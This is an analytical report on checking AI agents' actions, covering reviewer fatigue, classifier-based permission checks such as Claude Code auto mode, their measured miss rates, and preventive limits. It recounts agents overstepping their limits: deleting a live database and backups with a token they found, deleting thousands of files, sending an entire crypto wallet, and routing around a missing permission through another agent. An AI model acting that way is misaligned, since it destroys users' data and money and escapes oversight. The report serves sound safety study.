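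These results are for answers to medical questions, and the main analysis counts every wrong answer equally. To use the method for an agent's actions, a company would have to combine the confidence score with the loss that an error in each kind of action would cause. Otherwise a person would check a file edit with a 60% confidence score but not a payment with a 99% score, even if a wrong payment would cause a larger loss.

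### When each review weakens the others

The break-even rule assumes that reviews don't affect each other, but if reviewers tire, an extra review lowers their catch rate on the others. The cost of an extra review is then k plus that fall in the catch rate times the total expected harm from the actions already being reviewed.

Suppose the catch rate falls in a straight line, from 80% for a reviewer who reviews almost nothing to 40% for one who reviews all 1,000 actions. Each extra review then lowers it by 0.04 percentage points. With $4,000 of expected harm from payments under review, that drop adds $1.60 of expected harm, which raises the full cost of a routine review from $2 to $3.60. In the original example, a routine review averts only four cents of expected harm, so it isn't worth doing at either cost.

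Counting each review's effect on other reviews makes a large difference if a routine error costs $500. A routine review by a fresh reviewer then averts $4, twice its direct cost, so under the simple rule every action should be reviewed, for a net benefit of about $1,580. When that effect is counted, the best number of reviews is only 104, with a net benefit of about $3,190. Reviewing only the eight payments would give almost as much, at $3,170.

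Turan simulated the same problem with a different curve. The reliability of the reviewer after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is now the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th review, and 20% from the 65th onwards. The guard decides which of the 125 actions to escalate, so a dangerous action can get through because the guard allows it or because a tired reviewer approves it.

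| Capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, escalating everything lets through more danger than escalating about two-thirds of the actions. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption. The result also depends on the order of the reviews. If the reviewer could always take the riskiest actions first, the formula implies that adding safer ones at the end would do no harm. A company can sort a queue of emails this way, but an agent waiting for permission to continue usually can't wait until the end of the day.

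An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation of a reviewer with a capacity of 25 escalations, a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions lets the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalates 26% of them keeps the success rate at zero until there are about 100 harmless actions. The success rate eventually reaches its ceiling of 80% with either guard, so a more selective guard only delays the attack.

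*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a learning-to-defer method that counts how many cases a person has handled and may leave a hard case to the AI system if the person is likely to be tired. FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods at the same level of human involvement, but the tests used image classification and simulated people. In one version, the simulated person's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as they warm up, and then falls towards 70%.

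### Do reviewers tire in practice?

In laboratory experiments, people often detect fewer brief signals the longer they watch for them. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces this finding to experiments by Mackworth in 1948. It is less clear whether the same happens to experts at work.

The largest study of this, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), found no such decline. It analysed screening images from over a million women, read by 360 experts. The rate of cancers detected did not fall over 200 consecutive cases, more than two hours of work for most experts. The share of women called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because of fewer false alarms, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The experts chose their own pace and breaks, which someone answering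 an agent's requests may not be able to do.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies in real workplaces. One study of radar operators reported a decline after 30 to 45 minutes, and another found none. Airport baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour with optional breaks did as well as those who worked for 20 minutes. In Norway, readers detected about 5% fewer cancers over the first 100 cases, and their false alarms fell by 19%.

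Medical software is a closer comparison to approval requests, because it interrupts people who are busy with something else. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 clinicians who received over a million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional one they received per patient visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. But the total number of visits or patients made no clear difference, and acceptance of new reminders did not decline over the months.

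If approval requests work the same way as clinical reminders, removing repeated and unnecessary requests would help more than shortening reviewers' shifts. This is uncertain because the share of reminders clinicians accept doesn't measure how many real problems they catch, and a clinician who dismisses a reminder for the third time may be right.

The most direct evidence on AI agents comes from code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents had proposed. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period. Reviewers may have become less careful, or the agents' code may have improved. Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation, but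 they didn't measure the code's quality, so the data don't show what share of faulty changes reviewers caught.

Nobody seems to have measured a fatigue curve for approving agents' actions, and how much this matters depends on how concentrated the risk is. In the original example, any plausible curve leads to the same decision, because reviewing a routine action isn't worth the $2 it costs, even if the reviewer never tires. If routine errors cost $500 each, reviewing everything gives a higher net benefit than reviewing only the payments, but only if the overall catch rate stays above 58%, so a company in that position would need to know its own curve.

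The rarity of errors may be a bigger problem than fatigue. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people missed 10% of targets when targets were common and 30–40% when they were rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of cases with a target fell from 50% to 1%. When targets are rare, people can mostly still tell them from other items, but they require more evidence before reporting one.

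Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were dangerous, so its catch rates may be higher than those in ordinary use, where dangerous requests are rarer. In the 1,000-action example, one payment in 100 is wrong, so even a reviewer who checks only payments rarely sees an error.

Reid and colleagues recommend slipping known errors into the requests and recording how many the reviewers catch. They also suggest capping each reviewer's load, and slowing or pausing low-priority agents when the load exceeds the cap. Planting 20 errors early in a shift and 20 late would usually be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 40%, but not a fall from 80% to 70%.

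Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may itself improve detection. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, made people more willing to report targets when they became rare again. So a catch rate measured with planted errors may hold only while the company keeps planting them.

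## Should people or automated classifiers do the checking?

In the 1,000-action example, a routine action carries five cents of expected harm, so having a person check it for $2 isn't worthwhile. An automated classifier might check it for a fraction of a cent. A classifier that stops 80% of errors would avert four cents of expected harm per action, so it is worth running if it costs less than that and raises few false alarms. Classifiers can therefore check far more actions than people can. Whether they should also replace people on the most dangerous actions depends on how many errors each would catch.

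The best-documented case is auto mode in Claude Code, in which a classifier makes most approval decisions. Interactive sessions in current versions start in this mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

### How auto mode works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes three tiers of actions. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and search, run without a check. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because developers can inspect and undo them with version control. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, go to a classifier, which is a separate language model.

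The classifier has two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the model rereads the same information and reasons step by step before deciding. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user.

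The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they couldn't sway the verdict, and the tool output because it may contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, if the agent proposes to cancel a job by its number, the classifier may be unable to tell whose job it is.

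Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, 52 real "overeager" actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders. In an overeager action, the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user authorised, for example by deleting shared branches of a project when the user may have meant only local copies.

| | Harmless actions stopped | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
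| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check re-examines only the actions that the filter has flagged, so it can raise the miss rate by releasing a dangerous action but can't lower it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change may not mean to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

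The 17% is a rough figure because it is based on 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The actions also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out any overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

### What the error rates mean when danger is rare

Suppose that a million actions reach the classifier and 100 of them are dangerous. At Anthropic's error rates, the results would be:

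| | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 93 | 7 | about 85,000 |
| Both stages | 83 | 17 | about 4,000 |

With both stages, only about 2% of the blocked actions would be dangerous, even though the classifier stops one harmless action in 250. Harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate among them accounts for most of the blocked actions. If 10,000 of the million actions were dangerous, about 68% of the blocked actions would be dangerous at the same error rates.

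How much the 4,000 false alarms matter depends on who handles them. If a person spent two minutes on each, reviewing them all would take 133 hours and cost $8,000. In auto mode, the agent usually handles them by trying another approach, which uses a little computing time.

Compared with the filter alone, the slower check raises about 81,000 fewer false alarms but lets through about ten more dangerous actions, or roughly 7,800 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. If a false alarm costs ten cents, the slower check is worth using as long as a missed action causes less than about $780 in losses on average. If each false alarm takes $2 of a person's time, that limit rises to about $15,600.

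Neither limit is high enough to justify the extra misses on the example's payments, where an error costs $50,000. A company could therefore let the slower check release ordinary shell commands but send every flagged payment to a person. Errors are also much more common among the payments, at one in 100, so catching each extra error would add only about 77 false alarms. This assumes a classifier would be as accurate on payments as on coding commands, which Anthropic did not test.

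### The cost of checking in tiers

If the fast check costs c₁, the slow check costs c₂, and the filter flags a share f of actions, the average cost per action is

c₁ + f × c₂.

If f is 8.5% and a slow check costs ten times as much as a fast one, the average cost per action is 1.85 times that of a fast check, compared with 10 times if every action got the slow check. The real saving depends on the prices of the two checks. In auto mode, the slow check is relatively cheap because it reuses nearly all of the processing from the first stage.

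Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents. Claude Code's auto mode appears to cost much less. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an overhead of a small number of extra tokens per tool call, and the company stopped charging for it on several subscription plans in August.

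Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, saves money mainly by restricting what it can reach. Its actions normally run in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks they can affect. A second agent, Auto-review, examines only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval. According to OpenAI's documentation, these include blocked network requests and edits outside the permitted folders.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median time for the shortest display was 16 seconds. At that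 rate, a person would have needed over three hours to review the 720 requests.

OpenAI's Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, while Anthropic's auto mode caught 83% of real ones. This doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better, because synthetic cases may be easier. Anthropic's classifier caught 94% of synthetic data leaks, although those are also a different kind of danger. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review can be misled, doesn't guarantee security, and never examines what happens inside the sandbox.

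### How well do people check?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans, according to Anthropic. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for prompts as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That rate alone is weak evidence, because if one request in 10,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who cared only about danger would approve 99.99% of them. Auto-review approves 99.1%. The rejections show that users engage with plans, but users may have rejected most of those plans because they were unhelpful, not because they were dangerous.

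For many users, the realistic alternative to a classifier is no check at all. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

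In the code reviews that Yu and colleagues studied, reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about 0.5 fewer comments per review, while reviewers with stable approval rates wrote about as many as before. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, but better code could also explain it.

In Anthropic's most direct test, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

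Testers blocked about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the closest thing to a measured fatigue curve for approvals, since Turan assumed a curve rather than measuring one. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start, so the decline may partly reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

The test probably makes people look worse than they are at work. Testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or customers at risk, so approving a destructive command may have seemed harmless. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. The published comparison gives no false alarm rates, which matter because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Still, developers working on their own projects would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous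 commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

The results also show that an inattentive person adds little to a classifier. Testers blocked only six (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. Testers blocked a larger share, 15%, of the commands that auto mode caught, so some commands were apparently hard for both. Multiplying the two miss rates would therefore overstate the benefit of a second check.

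### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

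These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to serious harm overall. Suppose the safety systems flag one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the order. Auto mode sessions might well trigger more flags because they can contain more work. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

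Users also choose their mode. If they keep manual approval for sensitive systems, as Anthropic's documentation recommends, manual sessions will include more chances to do serious damage. That would make manual approval look worse than it is. A fairer test would randomly assign similar tasks to the two modes and count the harm in all sessions.

Anthropic commissioned or collaborated on two tests with outside organisations. In one, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier against synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never seen, which suggests it didn't come only from tuning to known examples.

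Trajectory Labs tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and other content could make the agent do harm. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times.

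### Why did an independent test find an 81% miss rate?

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting outdated files. In each case, the targets the user was entitled to change were next to similar ones the agent should leave alone, for example because they belonged to a colleague. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond the permitted targets. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%.

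Of those 115, 51 were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Among the actions the classifier did examine, it missed 64 of the 91 it should have stopped (70%) and stopped 32% of the harmless ones. The unexamined edits therefore explain only a small part of the gap between the 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17%.

Most of the gap probably comes from differences in how hard the cases were to judge. A miss rate depends on how easily a check can recognise dangerous actions, not on how common they are. Each of Anthropic's 52 actions had seemed wrong to someone at the time or afterwards, while Ji and colleagues looked for the boundary where a permitted action and a forbidden one look almost the same. They call their test a stress test and say its result is not directly comparable with the 17%.

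A more specific explanation is that the checkers may not be able to tell out-of-scope actions from permitted ones. In a November 2026 retest, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on a third agent, Qwen Code. The checkers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code, and they blocked out-of-scope actions at about the same rate as permitted ones.

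But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The answer key allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. A careful person who knew only what the checker knew might have approved the deletion too.

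Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated the permitted scope, and resubmitted the same actions:

| Checker | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Harmless stopped, original request | Harmless stopped, scope stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

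The first column differs slightly from the earlier rates because the checkers don't always give the same verdict on the same action. Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions. With samples this small, differences between the products mean little, but stating the scope greatly improved the results for all three products.

When the checkers in Codex and Qwen Code were replaced with stronger models from the same companies, their misses stayed about the same or rose slightly. But Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and identifying what users wanted. Both results make sense if a stronger model uses the information it has better but can't supply a rule that nobody has stated.

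Stating the scope also changed what the agents tried to do. All three agents repeated the tasks with an extra sentence stating the scope, and none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Yang and colleagues took these sentences from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Users would have to write their own and might forget a rule that matters.

### Can people set the rules in advance?

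*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three ways of controlling an agent on 113 people with no professional software background. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and the third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Everyone supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

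The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach, 20 percentage points less than people who approved every action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them. When asked, they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group. Yang and colleagues' results show what good rules could achieve, but Yan's suggest that people may be reluctant to commit to rules.

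Yan's figures also imply that people who had to approve each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, compared with about 54% for automated review. That difference may be due to chance, but 60% is far above the 13.6% among Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants had only 18 actions to consider, more than a third of which were overreach, and supervising them was their main job. Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. People may review reasonably well when they see few requests and have time to consider them, but poorly when the requests interrupt other work.

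### Thirty-six people overseeing a coding agent

People can miss errors in an agent's work even when they have time to check it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it had an error that the tests didn't detect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

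Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company that asked its reviewers how sure they were would therefore have learned little about which work contained errors.

Few of the failures happened because participants did no extra checks. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the required tests, but in 23 cases the check was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined a specific risk in the task, and 35 of these checks produced evidence of the error. Participants recognised the error in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. Two more errors became apparent in other ways.

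For example, one task required a program to subtract refunds from a customer's bill, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Testing a cancelled charge is also sensible, but it would not reveal this error.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this doesn't prove that slower review catches more errors. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17%, but each group had only six or seven people.

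After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden errors they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked no more often, but more of their checks addressed specific risks, and they were better at recognising what the results meant. Practice may explain part of the improvement. A company that already plants known errors among the requests its reviewers see could give this kind of feedback with little extra effort.

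Seeing a test fail seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the effect may be much smaller than it looks. The hidden errors also varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, so the 39% figure is not a general estimate of how well people review code.

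### What people still review better

Classifiers appear to be better for long streams of approval requests, especially when the user would otherwise approve them without reading or turn the checks off. The case for people is strongest when the decision depends on something the classifier doesn't know. For example, a user knows whether "old files" was meant to include a colleague's, and a manager may know that a supplier has just changed banks. Nobody seems to have tested people on the 128 ambiguous requests, so their advantage on such decisions is likely but unmeasured.

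Permission classifiers also don't check most of an agent's work for correctness. Auto mode's classifier judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice and the agent gets one digit of the account number wrong, the payment may still look authorised. A person or a simple program could catch the mistake by comparing the account number with the one on the invoice. It is harder to check by simple comparison whether a contract offer is wise or whether a message will offend a customer.

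Developers who use auto mode seem to check some kinds of actions themselves and leave the rest to the classifier. In the customer accounts that Vorwerck collected for Anthropic, an engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action by hand when Claude works on production infrastructure. At Garner Health, a platform engineering manager doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro reads Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. These are the choices of satisfied customers, and they don't show that people catch more errors than the classifier. But Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

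Reviewing plans may be another good use of people's attention, because one decision can set the direction of hundreds of actions. Reviewing a plan to delete old files, for example, lets the user specify whose files to delete before the agent starts. Approving a plan can't replace later checks, because the agent may depart from the plan or find something it doesn't cover.

For the most damaging actions, using both a classifier and a human reviewer can be worthwhile even if the person is a poor reviewer. Suppose a classifier catches 83% of the errors among the eight payments in the example, which leaves $680 of expected harm. A person who catches only 5% of the remaining errors, as Anthropic's testers did with the commands that auto mode missed, prevents about $35 of that harm for $16 of review time. A person who has the invoices and catches 80% prevents $544.

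## Which actions should be prevented instead of reviewed?

Even if a classifier and a person both check every payment in the 1,000-action example, an error that gets past them still costs $50,000. Prevention makes such an error impossible or limits how much it can cost. Nagaraj and Lee argue that when harm is irreversible, only prevention can keep the worst losses within a limit.

### The argument that only prevention works

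Nagaraj and Lee argue that a company has to prevent data leaks and can't just hold reserves against them, as a bank does for bad loans. Money a bank takes in later can make up for money it lost, but no reserve can make leaked data secret again.

They turn this into a theorem. Suppose a company sets a limit B on its agent's expected shortfall, for instance on the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. Let θ be the smallest loss an irreversible error can cause, p the probability of such an error in a session under the worst attack the company plans for, and τ the level of the expected shortfall (0.99 for the worst 1%). Then, however much the company spends on review and on ways to undo damage,

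ES_τ(loss) ≥ θ × min{1, p / (1 − τ)}.

If the right-hand side is larger than B, the company can't meet its limit without prevention.

In the illustration, an irreversible error costs at least $50,000 (θ) and occurs in about 0.59% of sessions (p). With τ at 0.99, these sessions make up about 59% of the worst 1%, so the average loss in the worst 1% is at least $29,700, compared with a limit of $2,500. In the simulation, the average never fell below $148,000, because most of these errors cost more than the minimum. A company can do this calculation before it builds the agent, but it has to estimate p and θ.

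The result depends on the kind of limit. If the company only required that 99% of sessions stay below $2,500, errors in 0.59% of sessions would fall within the exempt 1%, and the company could meet the requirement with enough review and reversal.

The comparison with capital also fits some harms better than others. A company can't get back a payment that has gone to a thief, but it can cover the loss with reserves or insurance. If it can absorb a $50,000 loss, it may reasonably judge its payments by average cost rather than by a limit on the worst cases. Reserves and insurance can't restore a patient's privacy or the only copy of a manuscript.

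### Can review stop an irreversible action?

The proof is short because it relies mostly on one assumption, that review and reversal do nothing to reduce the loss from irreversible actions. This is true of reversal by definition, and of any review that takes place after the action. But a reviewer who has to approve a payment before the agent sends it can stop a wrong one.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review stops a share q of irreversible errors, the bound is multiplied by 1 − q. In their illustration, review would have to stop more than 98% of the errors to bring the bound from $148,000 to below $2,500. A check with auto mode's 17% miss rate would leave it at about $25,000. In an earlier simulation of theirs, reviewers could block irreversible transfers and stopped 90% of the harmful actions they examined. The reviewers didn't have time to examine everything, and about 660 irreversible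 transfers per million sessions still went through.

So their claim that review cannot work is too strong when reviewers approve actions before they are executed. Their numbers support a weaker claim, that a strict limit on rare, very large losses requires a catch rate that many reviewers won't reach.

The disagreement is partly about words. In a later chapter, Nagaraj and Lee model agents that people or software monitor continuously. If irreversible errors occur at a rate Λ and take effect instantly, the probability of at least one within a time T is

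1 − e^(−ΛT),

however many monitors there are. The eight payments in the example produce 0.08 expected errors per batch, which gives 7.7%. But if an action takes a while to become final, a monitor can stop it, provided that detecting the error and reacting take less time than that. Nagaraj and Lee count a settlement delay or a confirmation step as prevention for this reason. By that definition, required approval before execution is prevention too, and the practical question is how often it fails.

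### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, reported that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the data and the backups stored with it in a single nine-second call. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

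PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab writes that nobody had asked the agent to delete a database, and that the agent treated the deletion as a step towards fixing something unrelated. It found an access token on the user's machine and sent the command directly to Railway's API. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one project. Deletions made through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but the API carried them out immediately. The same command also made the backups look unavailable.

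Railway later recovered the data, so the deletion was reversible, though not by the customer. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to the API, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) gives this incident as the reason.

A narrower token could have kept the agent away from the live database. The delay would have let PocketOS itself undo the deletion, probably with a much shorter outage. The delay would also have worked whichever token the agent had found.

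### What each preventive measure changes

Expected harm is roughly probability times severity times blast radius, and each preventive measure acts mainly on one of these.

Withholding a permission makes an action impossible if the agent has no other way to carry it out. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy head of information security, advises companies that fear losing a live database to remove the delete action from the agent's tools. Clinton also suggests letting an email agent write drafts but not send them. Removing the tool isn't enough if the agent can run commands and find a token, as the PocketOS agent could, so the agent's credentials have to be limited as well.

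An agent can also get around a missing permission by asking another agent that has it. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that helps respond to outages. It could read logs, post in Slack and draft documents, but not change code. In November 2025 Anthropic moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During a later incident, the agent found the cause of the fault and asked a coding agent over Slack to write a fix. The most important limit still held, because a person reviewed the fix before it went live.

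Isolated environments limit the damage an agent can do. In the incident that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, no run lost live data when the project's tests used a temporary database. The isolation has to be technical, because telling an agent to stay inside a folder is not enough. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that in September 2026 Claude Code deleted roughly 48,000 real project files in 103 seconds, despite instructions to change only a test copy. A Windows directory junction, a link that makes one folder appear inside another, had obscured where the copy ended. A separate machine with no access to the originals would have protected them.

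Isolation can also cover outgoing traffic. If an agent can connect only to addresses on an approved list, an attacker who takes control of it will find it much harder to send stolen data out. Clinton considers this restriction the strongest control against attackers who hide instructions in what an agent reads.

Spending limits reduce the severity of an agent's mistakes. In February 2026 a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small donation in cryptocurrency and sent everything it held. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) puts the loss at $441,000. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, values it at about $250,000 and reports that the agent sent 1,000 times the intended amount. By either estimate the intended donation was worth a few hundred dollars, so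 a limit of $1,000 per transfer would have allowed it and blocked the mistake. Nobody can reverse a transfer on a blockchain, so the limit would have had to apply before the transfer. Nagaraj and Lee note that trading firms enforce such limits at the exchange gateway, which rejects any order above the limit.

A limit on each transfer should be paired with a limit on the total, or the agent can still lose $50,000 in 50 transfers of $1,000. Rate limits similarly restrict how much damage other actions can do in a given time. If Claude Code had been able to delete only 100 files a minute, it would have deleted about 170 in those 103 seconds. A rate limit would not have helped PocketOS, which lost everything in one call.

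Delaying an action and letting people cancel it in the meantime reduces the severity of mistakes, but only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends. This works well for deletions, because people seldom need data to disappear immediately, and poorly for urgent warnings to customers.

Backups make data loss less severe, but they don't help with a wrong payment or a leak. They also have to be somewhere the agent can't reach. In November 2026, Claude deleted law professor William Baude's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes while handling a request to renumber pages. According to Cross, Baude got the files back only because Dropbox kept earlier versions outside Claude's reach.

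Two-person approval makes a harmful action less likely, and it prevents one malicious employee or one hijacked account from authorising an action alone. It is still a form of review, though a stronger one, so it too will miss some harmful actions, especially if each person assumes the other has checked carefully.

Some companies may want to block certain actions even when the user or the agent requests them, such as deleting a database together with all its backups. A block stops every action the rule recognises, and it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. Rules that look for particular commands are easy to get around, because there are many ways to write a deletion, so it is safer to put the rule in the system that carries out the action. Blocks work best for actions that almost nobody needs, since frequent exceptions would mean that someone has to approve requests again.

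### Capping the loss from a payment

In the 1,000-action example, the company could have the agent send each supplier $1,000 first and the rest only after the supplier confirms receipt. A payment to the wrong account would then lose $1,000 instead of $50,000, and the expected harm from the eight payments would be 8 × 1% × $1,000 = $80.

The table compares this with other measures. It assumes that a second approver catches 40% of the errors the first missed, and that staff notice and cancel 90% of wrong payments during a delay.

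| Measure | Factor it reduces | Expected harm from payments | Average loss in the worst 5% of batches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | $4,000 | $52,800 |
| Review with an 80% catch rate | Probability | $800 | $16,100 |
| Review by two people | Probability | $480 | $9,700 |
| Delay with a right to cancel | Severity | $400 | $8,100 |
| Loss capped at $1,000 | Severity | $80 | $1,100 |
| Cap and review with an 80% catch rate | Both | $16 | $390 |

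Review alone would have to catch 98% of errors to do as well as the cap. To keep the average loss in the worst 5% of batches below $5,000, review would have to catch about 94%, while the cap meets that limit without any review. Review is still worth adding to the cap, because checking a capped payment costs $2 and prevents $8 of harm.

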